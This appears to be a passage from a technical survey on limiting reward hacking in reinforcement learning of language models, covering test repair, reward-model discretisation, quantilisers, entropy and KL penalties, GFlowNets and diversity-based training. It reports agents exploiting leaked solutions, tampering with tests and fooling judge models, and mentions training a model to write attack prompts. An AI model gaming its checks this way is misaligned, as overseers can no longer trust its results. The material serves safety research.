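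Automatic repairs can easily make the reward reject correct solutions. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models rejected the known correct solution. If a test rejects all honest solutions to a task, only hacks can pass. Running each new test on a known correct solution catches the most obvious cases, though the test may still reject a correct solution that works differently.

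### Do models find new exploits after a patch?

The few reports from real training runs are fairly encouraging. During work on *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent in training learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which made the judging model accept wrong results. The developers added a general check on style and saw no hacking in later runs.

*Maco-RL* (2026) trains agents on a mixture of tasks. In an early run, 43% of the rewarded attempts in one coding environment exploited solutions left where the agent could find them, for example in package caches or copies of the source code. The developers removed these solutions and protected the test files against tampering. Such repairs are particularly attractive because they eliminate a hack without making the test reject any honest answer.

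Gupta and Joshi describe a more demanding check, on a judge that wrongly approved certain short strings. Researchers retrained the judge to reject the known strings. The average number of wrong approvals during a training run then fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight runs that had previously collapsed did so again. But a fresh search found new strings that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so training with a more capable model or for longer might still collapse.

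Some environments are also much harder to secure than others. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) used one AI system to attack the tests and another to repair them. The success rate of publicly known exploits fell from 62% to zero on KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors. It fell only from 50% to 39% on Terminal Bench, where agents work at a command line and have many more ways to interfere. These figures cover known exploits, so they are little guide to what a model might discover while training. Only seven of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed tested a defence against learnable exploits during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

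### Treating near-equal outputs as ties

Reward models have a different weakness. They give almost every answer a slightly different score, so training favours one of two equally good answers for no good reason. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *oversensitivity*. In its example, a popular reward model scored answers to a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic scored −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both won titles there that year. Jack Sock, who did not, scored −18.8, which is higher than Farah.

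They propose two measures, using a tolerance ε below which a difference in score counts as a tie:

discriminative ability = P( r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better than b )

specificity = P( |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good )

A score can have perfect discriminative ability but no specificity. Suppose true quality has two levels one point apart, and the score adds an error uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5 points. The better answer always scores higher, but two equally good answers almost never tie. Counting scores within ε of each other as ties raises specificity to ε(2 − ε) but lowers discriminative ability to 1 − ε²/2. The average of the two is at most 5/6, at ε = 2/3. Rounding each score to the nearer quality level makes both measures perfect.

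In practice nobody knows where the levels are, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate which of the reward model's scores really differ. They score each answer four times with *dropout*, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units, and use the spread of the four scores as the uncertainty. They then group answers so that the scores of any two in a group probably differ by less than a chosen amount, and use the group's rank as the reward.

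For example, suppose two scores differ by 4, each with a standard deviation of 3. The probability that the real difference is below 10 is about 92%, so the answers can share a group if the required probability is 80%. If the scores differ by 8, the probability is only 68% and the answers can't share a group.

They tested four reward models on questions with several equally good answers.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, before and after grouping | Specificity, before and after grouping |
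|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2%, 97.4% | 42.4%, 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1%, 96.0% | 45.2%, 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0%, 82.6% | 41.4%, 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3%, 85.4% | 35.4%, 56.0% |

Grouping always raised specificity, but it sometimes gave a good answer the same score as a bad one. For Skywork V1, the share of questions on which every good answer scored higher than every bad one fell from 99% to 75%.

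In the next experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed reward model, using pairs of answers of which 80% rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A language model trained on the raw score hedged more and more, and eventually followed instructions less well. A model trained on grouped scores hedged much less and kept its performance. Cutting off extreme scores, rather than grouping them, worked well when 10% of the pairs rewarded hedging but failed badly at 20%.

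With ordinary reward models, grouping improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14. Some of those 14 are hard to interpret because each used only three runs. In one, accuracy on a mathematics test averaged 51.6% with raw scores and 33.4% with grouped scores, but one failed run made the average too uncertain to count as a decline. In some of the 10 improved comparisons, training still made the language model worse, but grouping reduced the decline. On the same mathematics test, the model scored 47.2% before training, 39.5% after training on GRM's raw scores and 45.9% after training on its grouped scores.

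In the filter model, ties help because training cannot favour a hack over an honest answer with the same reward. In the earlier programming example, copied answers score 10 and sound programs 8. If a coarser score rates both as good, a policy trained with a weak KL penalty produces copied answers 2% of the time and averages 7.84 in true reward, the same as the quantiliser with q = 50%. This works only when the hack's advantage is small enough that both answers fall in the same group. A hack that scored 50 would be in a higher group of its own and still rank first.

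### How coarse is too coarse?

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares degraded rewards in a task where the true reward can be calculated exactly. A language model explained why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request, and the true reward measured whether the explanation cited the facts that settled the decision. The researchers trained the model for 150 steps on each reward. They also measured each reward's *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting half. Two figures in a cell come from two runs.

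| Reward used in training | Selection error | Steps that taught nothing | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 11, 24 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Treats certain related facts as the same | 3% | 9, 12 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Checks only the allow/block decision | 50% | 137 | 0.71 |
| Checks only that the cited facts are enough | 21% | 68, 51 | 0.67, 0.64 |

The model's true reward started at 0.73. Merging related facts did little harm, because the reward still ranked nearly all explanations correctly. Checking only the decision was far too coarse. The model almost always got the decision right, so nearly all its explanations received the same reward, and the training method uses only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. The last reward in the table had a loophole. The model learned to cite nearly every available fact, which is always enough to settle the decision, and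 its true reward fell below the starting level.

When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and software, the amount of damage varied widely, but the broad pattern held. Selection error can be measured without a training run, using a set of prepared explanations. But someone has to know which explanations are better, and outside such artificial tasks that usually means paying people to judge them.

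## Spreading probability over many high-scoring outputs

To restrict an agent, designers need a standard for acceptable outputs, such as trusted demonstrations or a better test. If they have neither, they can have the agent choose at random among many high-scoring outputs, so that they don't depend on any single one.

### Why an unpredictable choice can help

Suppose 20 outputs score well and one of them is a hack. An agent that picks one of the 20 at random gets the hack 5% of the time, wherever it ranks. An agent that always picks the top-scoring output gets the hack every time if the hack ranks first, and never otherwise. The random choice is safer because, as explained earlier, flawed outputs tend to be the ones a maximising agent prefers.

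Everitt and colleagues compare this with the sorting algorithm Quicksort, which is fast on a randomly ordered list but very slow on a few particular orderings. Programmers who can't rule out those orderings have it shuffle the list first. Shuffling doesn't help if the list is already random, but it means that no particular ordering is reliably slow. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always plays rock will lose to anybody who notices.

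### Choosing evenly above a bar

The agent that Everitt and colleagues propose first explores until it has visited every state, meaning every situation it can be in. It then picks one state uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a state is *corrupt* if its observed reward differs from its true reward. The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

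- At most m of the n states are corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay wherever it likes.
- High rewards are plentiful: for every δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the states have a reward of δ or more.

The accepted set therefore contains at least (1 − δ) · n states. At worst, m of these are corrupt and worth nothing, and the rest are worth exactly δ, so

average true reward ≥ δ · [ 1 − m / ((1 − δ) · n) ]

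Raising the bar makes the honest states in the accepted set better, but it also shrinks the set, so that corrupt states can make up more of it. The right-hand side is largest at δ = 1 − √(m/n), where it equals (1 − √(m/n))². No agent can average more than 1, so the *regret*, meaning the shortfall from the best possible agent, is at most

1 − (1 − √(m/n))²

If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the best reward threshold is 0.968, and at least 32 states meet it. The agent has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt state and otherwise gets a reward of at least 0.968, so its regret is at most 0.06.

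| Corrupt states | Best bar | Smallest possible accepted share | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 3% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 20% | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.75 |

Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can have a regret close to 1, even with only two corrupt states. So can an agent that treats the observed reward merely as evidence about the true reward. This second agent cannot check which states are corrupt, so it still settles on the one state it rates highest, which may be worthless.

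Taylor's quantiliser draws from a trusted distribution, and its guarantee depends on how much harm that distribution contains. Everitt and colleagues' agent needs no demonstrations because it weights every state equally. It is in effect a quantiliser with a uniform reference distribution, except that it chooses among states above a fixed reward threshold rather than among a fixed top fraction. Its guarantee therefore depends on corrupt states being rare among all possible states and good states being common. These conditions fit programming poorly, because almost no string of characters is a working program, and the strings that pass a weak test could easily include more hacks than solutions.

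Everitt and colleagues tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. Most other tiles were worth 0.1. They compared the agent with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action. One version took the action with the highest learned value 90% of the time. The other, called *softmax*, chose at random but favoured actions with higher values. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. The last column shows what an exactly even choice among the goal and corrupt tiles would earn.

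| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The results with two or four goals are close to what an even choice would give. With one goal they are well below that, especially at the higher bars, so those agents must have ended up on the corrupt tile more than half the time.

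Individual results also vary widely around the averages, because each agent picks one tile and stays there. With four goals, about one agent in five should end up on the corrupt tile. That may be acceptable to somebody running thousands of agents, but with a single agent there is about a 20% chance of getting almost nothing.

### What the agent should count

Softmax also chooses at random, but it did badly because it randomises over actions, and many actions can lead to the same corrupt state. Suppose an agent has 100 actions. One leads to an honest state with a reward of 0.99, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The observed rewards are so close that softmax picks each action, including the honest one, about 1% of the time. An *epsilon-greedy* agent takes a random action a fixed share of the time and otherwise takes the action with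 the highest observed reward. If 10% of its choices are random, it reaches the honest state only 0.1% of the time. Making either agent more random cannot raise the figure above 1%. An agent that chooses evenly between the two states reaches the honest one half the time.

Randomising over whole policies can fail in the same way, so Everitt and colleagues count the states that supply a policy's reward when they extend their agent to tasks where it can't stay in one state and keep collecting reward. For each policy, the extended agent calculates how much of the average observed reward comes from each state. It then looks for policies whose rewards come from non-overlapping sets of states, with each state in a set contributing at least δ divided by the size of the set. It picks one of these policies with probability proportional to the size of its set, because a single flaw is unlikely to explain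 reward from many states.

If the sets contain M states in total, the regret is at most 1 − δ · (1 − m/M). This guarantee is often weak, because an agent that spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states gets little reward from any of them, so δ has to be close to zero. The agent also has to evaluate every policy, and Everitt and colleagues intend the definition for theory only.

For a language model, the equivalent question is whether to spread probability evenly over texts or over kinds of solution. Suppose a task has ten sound methods, each of which can be written as 20 different programs, and one trick that fools the tests and can be written as 800. Choosing uniformly among the 1,000 programs produces a hack 80% of the time, while choosing uniformly among the 11 kinds of solution produces one about 9% of the time.

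The boat race has the same difficulty. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a quantilising agent could choose among a large range of winning runs by giving up only about 20% of its points. But a boat can also circle a lagoon in many slightly different ways, so this works only if the agent counts all the circling routes as one source of points.

### An entropy bonus is a KL penalty

*Maximum-entropy learning* is a more practical way to randomise. It adds an entropy bonus of weight β to the average reward and maximises

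Σ p(x) · R(x) + β · H(p)

If there are K possible outputs and u is the uniform distribution, which gives each a probability of 1/K, then

D(p ‖ u) = Σ p(x) · log p(x) + log K = log K − H(p)

Since log K is the same for every policy, maximising entropy is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, as Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) note in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. An entropy bonus is therefore equivalent to a KL penalty that uses the uniform distribution as its reference instead of a trusted policy p₀. The best policy has p(x) proportional to exp(R(x)/β) with the entropy bonus, and to p₀(x) · exp(R(x)/β) with a KL penalty towards p₀.

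In both cases, scoring g points more than an honest answer multiplies a hack's odds relative to that answer by exp(g/β), but the starting odds differ. In the earlier programming example, copied answers make up 1% of human programs but are one of four possible outputs, so they start at 1% in one case and 25% in the other.

| β | Copied answers, uniform reference | Copied answers, human reference | Average true reward, uniform | Average true reward, human |
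|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 2% | 4.64 | 6.79 |
| 2 | 55% | 4% | 3.46 | 7.12 |
| 1 | 78% | 13% | 1.72 | 6.87 |

No entropy bonus, however large, can bring the share of copied answers below 25%. The uniform reference would be safer if people copied answers more than 25% of the time, or if there were hundreds of sound methods and people used only a few.

Developers sometimes use both terms at once. With a KL penalty of weight β and an entropy bonus of weight γ, the best policy is proportional to

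p₀(x)^( β/(β+γ) ) · exp( R(x)/(β+γ) )

The exponent on p₀ is less than 1, so the entropy bonus flattens the reference distribution and makes rare outputs more common. In the example, a KL penalty of weight 1 leaves copied answers at 13%. Adding an entropy bonus of weight 1 raises them to 19%, while increasing the KL penalty to 2 instead cuts them to 4%. The entropy bonus therefore partly undoes the KL penalty's protection when the hack is rare in the reference distribution.

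### What the robustness proofs cover

Maximum-entropy learning provably protects against some errors in the reward. The proofs imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then changes the rewards, within limits, to reduce the policy's reward as much as possible. Eysenbach and Levine showed that the maximum-entropy objective equals the average reward after the worst change in a particular set. Their later paper, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), explains that the opponent cannot lower any reward too much, and stresses that useful robustness requires a fairly large entropy bonus.

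Brekelmans and colleagues work out the limits exactly for a KL penalty towards any reference. Let Δ(x) be the amount by which the opponent lowers the reward of output x, with a negative value meaning a rise. The opponent may make any change for which

Σ p₀(x) · exp(Δ(x)/β) ≤ 1

For every such change,

average changed reward ≥ average original reward − β · D(p ‖ p₀)

The proof takes one step. An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, so

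Σ p(x) · log [ p₀(x) · exp(Δ(x)/β) / p(x) ] ≤ log Σ p₀(x) · exp(Δ(x)/β) ≤ 0

The left side equals the average of Δ/β under p, minus D(p ‖ p₀). The average loss is therefore at most β · D(p ‖ p₀).

In an example from Eysenbach and Levine's earlier paper, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the best policy takes the better action 73% of the time. The opponent's worst change lowers that action's reward to 1.62 and raises the other's to 1.62, so the policy is guaranteed an average of at least 1.62. If an agent always took the better action, the opponent could lower its reward almost to 1.31 by raising the reward of the unused action enormously. Randomising helps because the opponent can lower one reward only by raising another, and a varied policy sometimes takes the action whose reward has risen.

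The earlier proofs used plain entropy, which leaves out the constant log K. With a finite number of actions, every change in the resulting set raises rewards, so the set excludes the original reward. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that plots of this set wrongly suggest that maximum-entropy learning isn't robust to its own training reward and that a larger entropy bonus can make it less robust. Using the KL divergence from a uniform reference removes both problems.

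This guarantee does not fit reward hacking well, because a hack is worth less than its score and nothing else is worth more to make up for it. If Δ is positive for the hack and zero for every other output, the sum above exceeds 1, so the set excludes exactly the change that designers worry about. Subtracting a constant from every Δ brings the change back into the set and gives a usable version:

average true reward ≥ average proxy reward − β · D(p ‖ p₀) − β · log Σ p₀(x) · exp(Δ(x)/β)

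Here Δ(x) is the amount by which the proxy overrates output x. In the programming example, the proxy overrates copied answers by 10 points. With β = 2 and human programs as the reference, the last term is 1.8 and the policy's average true reward is guaranteed to be at least 5.3. With the uniform reference, the last term is 7.3 and the guarantee falls to 1.2. The actual averages, 7.12 and 3.46, are higher than the guarantees, and the human reference still does better. A large error does little harm only when the reference makes it rare, and a uniform reference makes it rare only if there are many other outputs.

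Randomness also helps when the agent has no adversary but the goal is uncertain. If a designer thinks solution A has a 90% chance of being right and solution B has a 10% chance, an agent that always tries A will never succeed if B is right. Eysenbach and Levine prove that an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds, using the same probabilities on every attempt, should try each solution in proportion to the square root of its chance of being right. Here that means trying A 75% of the time and B 25%, which takes 1.6 attempts on average, compared with 2 if the agent tries each in proportion to its chance. But this result requires a way to tell when an attempt has succeeded, which a flawed reward does not provide.

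A robot experiment in their later paper showed a similar advantage. Researchers trained a robot to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The robot trained only to maximise reward had learned a single route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy robot had learned many routes and often got past it. However, the experiment tested an unexpected change in the surroundings rather than a flawed reward. If the reward function had given extra reward for a bad route, both robots would have been drawn towards that route.

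### Sampling in proportion to reward

*Generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, are trained to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. The name comes from picturing probability as water that flows in at the start of a task and splits at every choice, so that each finished output receives an amount equal to its reward.

The four programs in the example have rewards of 5, 8, 8 and 10, which add up to 31. Suppose the network first picks between writing a real program and copying the answers. The real programs need 5 + 8 + 8 = 21 units of flow, so the network writes a real program with probability 21/31, or 68%. It then picks each sound method with probability 8/21. The overall probability of each sound method is therefore 21/31 × 8/21 = 8/31, or 26%, as the rule requires.

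One way to train such a network is to minimise

( log Z + log p(x) − log R(x) )²

where Z is an estimate of the total reward, learned during training. If this is zero for every output, then p(x) = R(x)/Z. The rule is a special case of maximum-entropy learning, with log R(x) as the reward and β = 1.

A GFlowNet should sample each finished object in proportion to its reward, however many routes lead to it. *Proof Flow* (2024), which used GFlowNets to train a model that proves theorems in the computer language Lean, notes that several sequences of proof steps can lead to the same point in a proof. Allowing for this requires a second model to predict the steps that led there, which would be hard to train and could make training less stable. A language model writing from left to right avoids this problem because it can produce each text in only one way, but it treats two wordings of the same hack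 as separate outputs and gives each its own share of the probability.

### The share that a hack still receives

A hack's probability depends on the sampling rule, the number of honest alternatives, and how far the hack outscores them. The table assumes that there is one hack and that every honest output scores 8.

| Rule | Hack scores 10, 1 honest output | Hack scores 10, 10 honest | Hack scores 10, 100 honest | Hack scores 1,000, 100 honest |
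|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly above a bar of 8 | 50% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| In proportion to reward | 56% | 11% | 1% | 56% |
| Maximum entropy, β = 1 | 88% | 42% | 7% | 100% |
| Always the top score | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only uniform sampling among outputs that score above a threshold is unaffected by how far the hack's score exceeds that threshold. Sampling in proportion to reward works almost as well when the scores are close, but a single hugely inflated score can take most of the probability. If 50 versions of the hack and 100 honest outputs all score above the threshold, and each version counts as a separate output, uniform sampling still produces the hack a third of the time.

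Sampling in proportion to reward also wastes samples on poor outputs when there are enough of them. Suppose 10,000 useless outputs score 1, 100 honest ones score 8, and one hack scores 10. The sampler produces a useless output 93% of the time, an honest one 7% of the time, and the hack less than 0.1% of the time. Developers can make higher-scoring outputs more likely by raising rewards to a power greater than 1 before sampling.

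| Power | Useless | Honest | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 95.3% | 2.3% |
| 16 | 0% | 74% | 26% |

A moderate power makes the sampler useful but allows some reward hacking, which becomes the same problem sampling was meant to avoid when the power is high.

### Versions for language models

In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) compared GFlowNet training with ordinary reinforcement learning by asking a model for a random whole number between 0 and 100. Before either kind of training, the model strongly favoured some numbers. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same reward for every valid number, taught it to give valid numbers but left the distribution heavily skewed. GFlowNet training made the distribution nearly uniform, with a KL divergence from uniform of about 0.0001, down from 3.37 before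 training.

Later methods for training models to reason use a different target. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) aims for p₀(x) · exp(R(x)/β), scaled to add up to 1, which is exactly the best policy under a KL penalty. *GFlowRL* has the same target. In the pure form described earlier, a pass/fail reward would make every accepted output equally likely, but with the reference p₀ included, it acts as the filter discussed earlier and leaves the hack fraction unchanged. These methods therefore restrict outputs as much as they diversify them. They have the same target as ordinary KL-penalised training but approach it differently.

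The settings also favour high scores very strongly. FlowRL uses the equivalent of β = 1/15 and GFlowRL uses the equivalent of β = 1/8, with rewards rescaled so that the answers to each question have a standard deviation of 1. If one answer scores one standard deviation above another, the target distribution multiplies its odds relative to the other answer by about 3 million in FlowRL and 3,000 in GFlowRL. Both methods divide the logarithms of the probabilities by the length of the answer to keep training stable. If all the answers have L tokens, this replaces β with β/L in the exact solution, which makes the preference even stronger. Training probably stops long before the model reaches the target, which would explain why its answers remain varied.

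GFlowRL's tests also cast doubt on whether FlowRL's benefits come from matching a target distribution. FlowRL trains a small extra network to estimate log Z. When the researchers replaced that network's output with random noise, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 36.2%, compared with 35.6% for the original. On an artificial target with three separate clusters, FlowRL spread its samples almost evenly and missed the clusters. GFlowRL instead estimates log Z from the batch of answers that training already produces.

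### A hope and a few measurements

Hu and colleagues write that diverse sampling "can help prevent 'reward hacking'" when people or an external reward guide the training. They say this in their ethics statement, as a possible benefit for future work, not as a finding.

Their arithmetic experiment comes closest to testing it. A model with 6 billion parameters had to add and subtract several numbers using a calculator that could handle only two at a time. The reward was the probability that the model, before this training, assigned to the working and the answer, which did not reliably distinguish good working from bad. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a method called PPO, found sequences that scored highly but did not even call the calculator correctly.

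| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| Imitating worked examples | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

This is encouraging because PPO clearly exploited a flaw and the GFlowNet reached much higher accuracy. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to covering the whole distribution instead of settling on one peak of the reward. But GFlowNet training also used a store of past outputs that began with 50 worked examples, which could have steered it towards proper use of the calculator. The reward also came from the original model's probabilities, so the target again had a reference built in. The table reports the share of correct answers but not how often each model produced high-scoring nonsense.

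The results for FlowRL and GFlowRL provide less evidence about hacking, because they come mainly from mathematics and programming tasks on which the researchers measured accuracy and variety. On the six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.9% with GFlowRL, 35.6% with FlowRL and 32.5% with GRPO, a common method that maximises reward. A language model rated the variety of their solutions at 3.93, 2.64 and 1.21 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 5. Varied reasoning seems to help a model find correct answers, but these comparisons don't show what happens when wrong answers earn more reward than correct ones.

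GFlowRL was also used to train a model that writes prompts to get other models to misbehave, a task where the reward is noisier. The model's attacks succeeded 82.5% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 80.1% for the best previous method, while FlowRL failed to train. Classifiers judged whether each attack had worked, so the figures may include attacks that only fooled a classifier.

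## Producing several different solutions and choosing later

Choosing at random among high-scoring outputs makes a hack less likely, but the designers still get only one output, and it may be a hack. If they can evaluate a few outputs by a more careful method than the proxy reward, they can ask for several different solutions and choose one afterwards.

### What the argument assumes

The argument for doing this has three premises:

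- The proxy reward is imperfect. Some high-scoring outputs are hacks, and nobody can tell which from the score.
- Different kinds of solution fail for different reasons, so a flaw that ruins one kind often spares the others.
- A later check exists. It is more accurate than the proxy or makes different mistakes, but it costs too much to run on everything the agent produces.

If all three conditions hold, a varied set of solutions is more likely to contain a good one than an equally large set of similar solutions, and the later check can pick it out.

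Suppose each of k candidates is good with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is good is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 20%, this is 67% for five candidates and 89% for ten. But candidates often fail together. In a simple model of this, a shared cause settles the fate of the whole set with probability c, making every candidate good with probability p and every candidate bad otherwise. With probability 1 − c, the candidates are independent. The correlation between any two candidates is then c, and the chance of at least one good candidate is

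c · p + (1 − c) · [ 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ ]

| Correlation | 1 candidate | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 67% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 53% | 68% | 76% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 34% | 41% | 44% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.7, fifty candidates are worth less than three independent ones, which would include a good one 49% of the time.

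Some evidence suggests that different strategies fail on different problems. In *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model large industrial optimisation problems and told it to use a general-purpose solver, an exact algorithm or a heuristic search. The three strategies solved only partly overlapping sets of problems. But these were failures of ability, and a flawed score may misjudge solutions from all three in the same way.

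Their results also show that repeated attempts can be far from independent. One of their trained models solved 23.6% of the 220 problems on the first attempt. If every attempt on every problem had the same independent chance of success, eight attempts per problem would solve 88% of them. The actual figure was 35.9%. The sampling settings differed slightly between the two tests, but most of the gap must come from problems on which nearly every attempt fails.

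A varied set of solutions helps little without a good check. Suppose 20% of candidates are good, and a check passes 90% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones. Then 18% of all candidates are good and pass, while 4% are bad and pass, so a passing candidate is good 82% of the time. Producing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one passes, but doesn't raise that 82%.

The argument also depends on rejected candidates doing no harm. A program that nobody runs does none, but an agent that tries fifty plans on a live computer system can do damage before any plan is rejected. If each plan has an independent 1% chance of doing serious damage, the same formula gives about a 40% chance that at least one does.

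### A batch of molecules

Drug design fits these assumptions well. A computer model scores a huge number of molecules with little computation, chemists make a small batch of them, and laboratory tests show which ones have the desired effect. A molecule that fails in a test tube costs money but doesn't harm patients. Molecules built around the same core structure often succeed or fail together, and the model is likely to make the same mistake about all of them.

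As an invented example of what variety adds, suppose a laboratory can test 96 molecules. One in five families of molecules has members with the desired effect, and in those families half the members have it.

| Batch | Average number that work | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 96 molecules from one family | 9.6 | 20% |
| 8 molecules from each of 12 families | 9.6 | 93% |
| 1 molecule from each of 96 families | 9.6 | Over 99.9% |

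The average is the same in every row, but the single family usually yields nothing and occasionally yields about 48 molecules that all work in a similar way. A near-certain chance of a few working molecules is much better for a project that needs one good starting point.

Including several families in a batch can be worthwhile even if the additional ones look worse than the favourite. If the favourite has a 30% chance of working and eleven others have only 10% each, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the twelve works. One way to fill such a batch is to sample molecules in proportion to reward, as a GFlowNet does.

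The laboratory test is itself only a proxy for helping patients, so chemists have reason to take several families forward to the next stage too.

### Keeping the best solution of each kind

*Quality-diversity search* builds a varied set by making solutions compete only with others of the same kind. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, describe such algorithms as rewarding solutions that both perform well and behave in new ways, while maintaining an archive of varied strategies. A common version works like this:

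1. Divide the possible solutions into kinds, using some measurable feature of their behaviour.
2. Take a solution from the archive and change it slightly at random.
3. Score the new version and work out which kind it is.
4. Keep it if the archive has nothing of that kind, or if it scores higher than the current holder of that place.

The search repeats the last three steps many times. In the earlier programming example, it would keep one partial solution, one program for each sound method and one program of copied answers. An ordinary search would keep only the copied answers. A later check on the archive could reject the copied answers and still leave two sound programs.

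Cully, Clune and colleagues used this approach for a six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015). They searched in simulation for fast gaits and built an archive of them, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. When they damaged the real robot, it tried promising gaits from the archive until one worked well enough, usually within two minutes. The simulation was a poor proxy for a damaged robot, so the final choice depended on how well the gaits worked on the real one.

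How well the archive confines a hack depends on how the designers define the kinds of solution. If the archive sorts programs by method, the program of copied answers takes only one place, however high it scores. If it sorts them by length, versions of that program could take every place, because anybody can pad it with useless lines. The later check would then receive a hundred programs that all fail for the same reason.

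### Training a language model on sets of answers

Quality-diversity search keeps an archive of solutions, whereas the polychromic objectives of Hamid and colleagues train a single policy to produce varied sets of solutions. These objectives multiply a set's average reward by its diversity. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to language models. For each problem, the model writes eight answers and a second language model groups them by reasoning strategy. A set's diversity is the number of different strategies in it divided by the number of answers.

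The training procedure scores every set of a given size drawn from the eight answers. It credits each answer with the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average over all sets. Answers with positive credit become more likely. With a pass/fail reward, sets of four would score as follows.

| Set of four answers | Average reward | Diversity | Set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct, one strategy | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
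| Four correct, three strategies | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Three correct and one wrong, four strategies | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Three correct and one hack that passes, four strategies | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A wrong answer that uses a new strategy can therefore earn as much credit as a correct answer that uses a familiar one. Orney and colleagues intend this, so that a model keeps working on a promising strategy that hasn't succeeded yet. But a hack that passes earns credit both as a success and as a new strategy, so adding it raises the score more than repeating an honest method would.

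The credit for wrong answers can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose a problem has only one strategy that passes, and every wrong answer counts as a new strategy. If the model is right with probability a, sets of n answers have an average score of

a − a² · (n − 1)/n

The score is highest when accuracy is a = n/(2(n − 1)), which is 67% for sets of four. A model that was always right would score 0.25, and one that was wrong a third of the time would score 0.33. In practice the grouping model should treat many failures as the same strategy, which would weaken the incentive to be wrong some of the time.

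Orney and colleagues found no sign of such a loss in their mathematics tests. They measured *coverage*, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, which is what matters to a designer who can reliably check the answers later. Poly-EPO improved coverage by up to 20%. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, or with a separate bonus for diversity, had lower coverage than the untrained model, starting at k as low as 32. The number of successful strategies per problem kept rising under Poly-EPO but began to fall after about 200 steps of ordinary training.

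*Rewarding the Rare* instead adjusts the credit for each individual answer, dividing it by f^α, where f is the number of answers that share its strategy and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. On competition mathematics, average coverage over up to 256 answers was 30.2% before training, 27.3% after ordinary training and 33.5% with this method. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, the method only restored coverage to the untrained model's 29.1%.

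These results measure accuracy, coverage and variety on tasks with known answers, not whether a varied set of solutions contains fewer hacks when the reward is flawed.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, came closer to such a test. They trained models on a reward model's score for everyday requests and had a different model judge the results. They multiplied each answer's score by its diversity, the share of other answers to the same prompt that differed from it in meaning. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way won 55.2% of comparisons on one benchmark, against 48.7% with ordinary training. On creative-writing prompts, it won 68.8%, against 61.1%.

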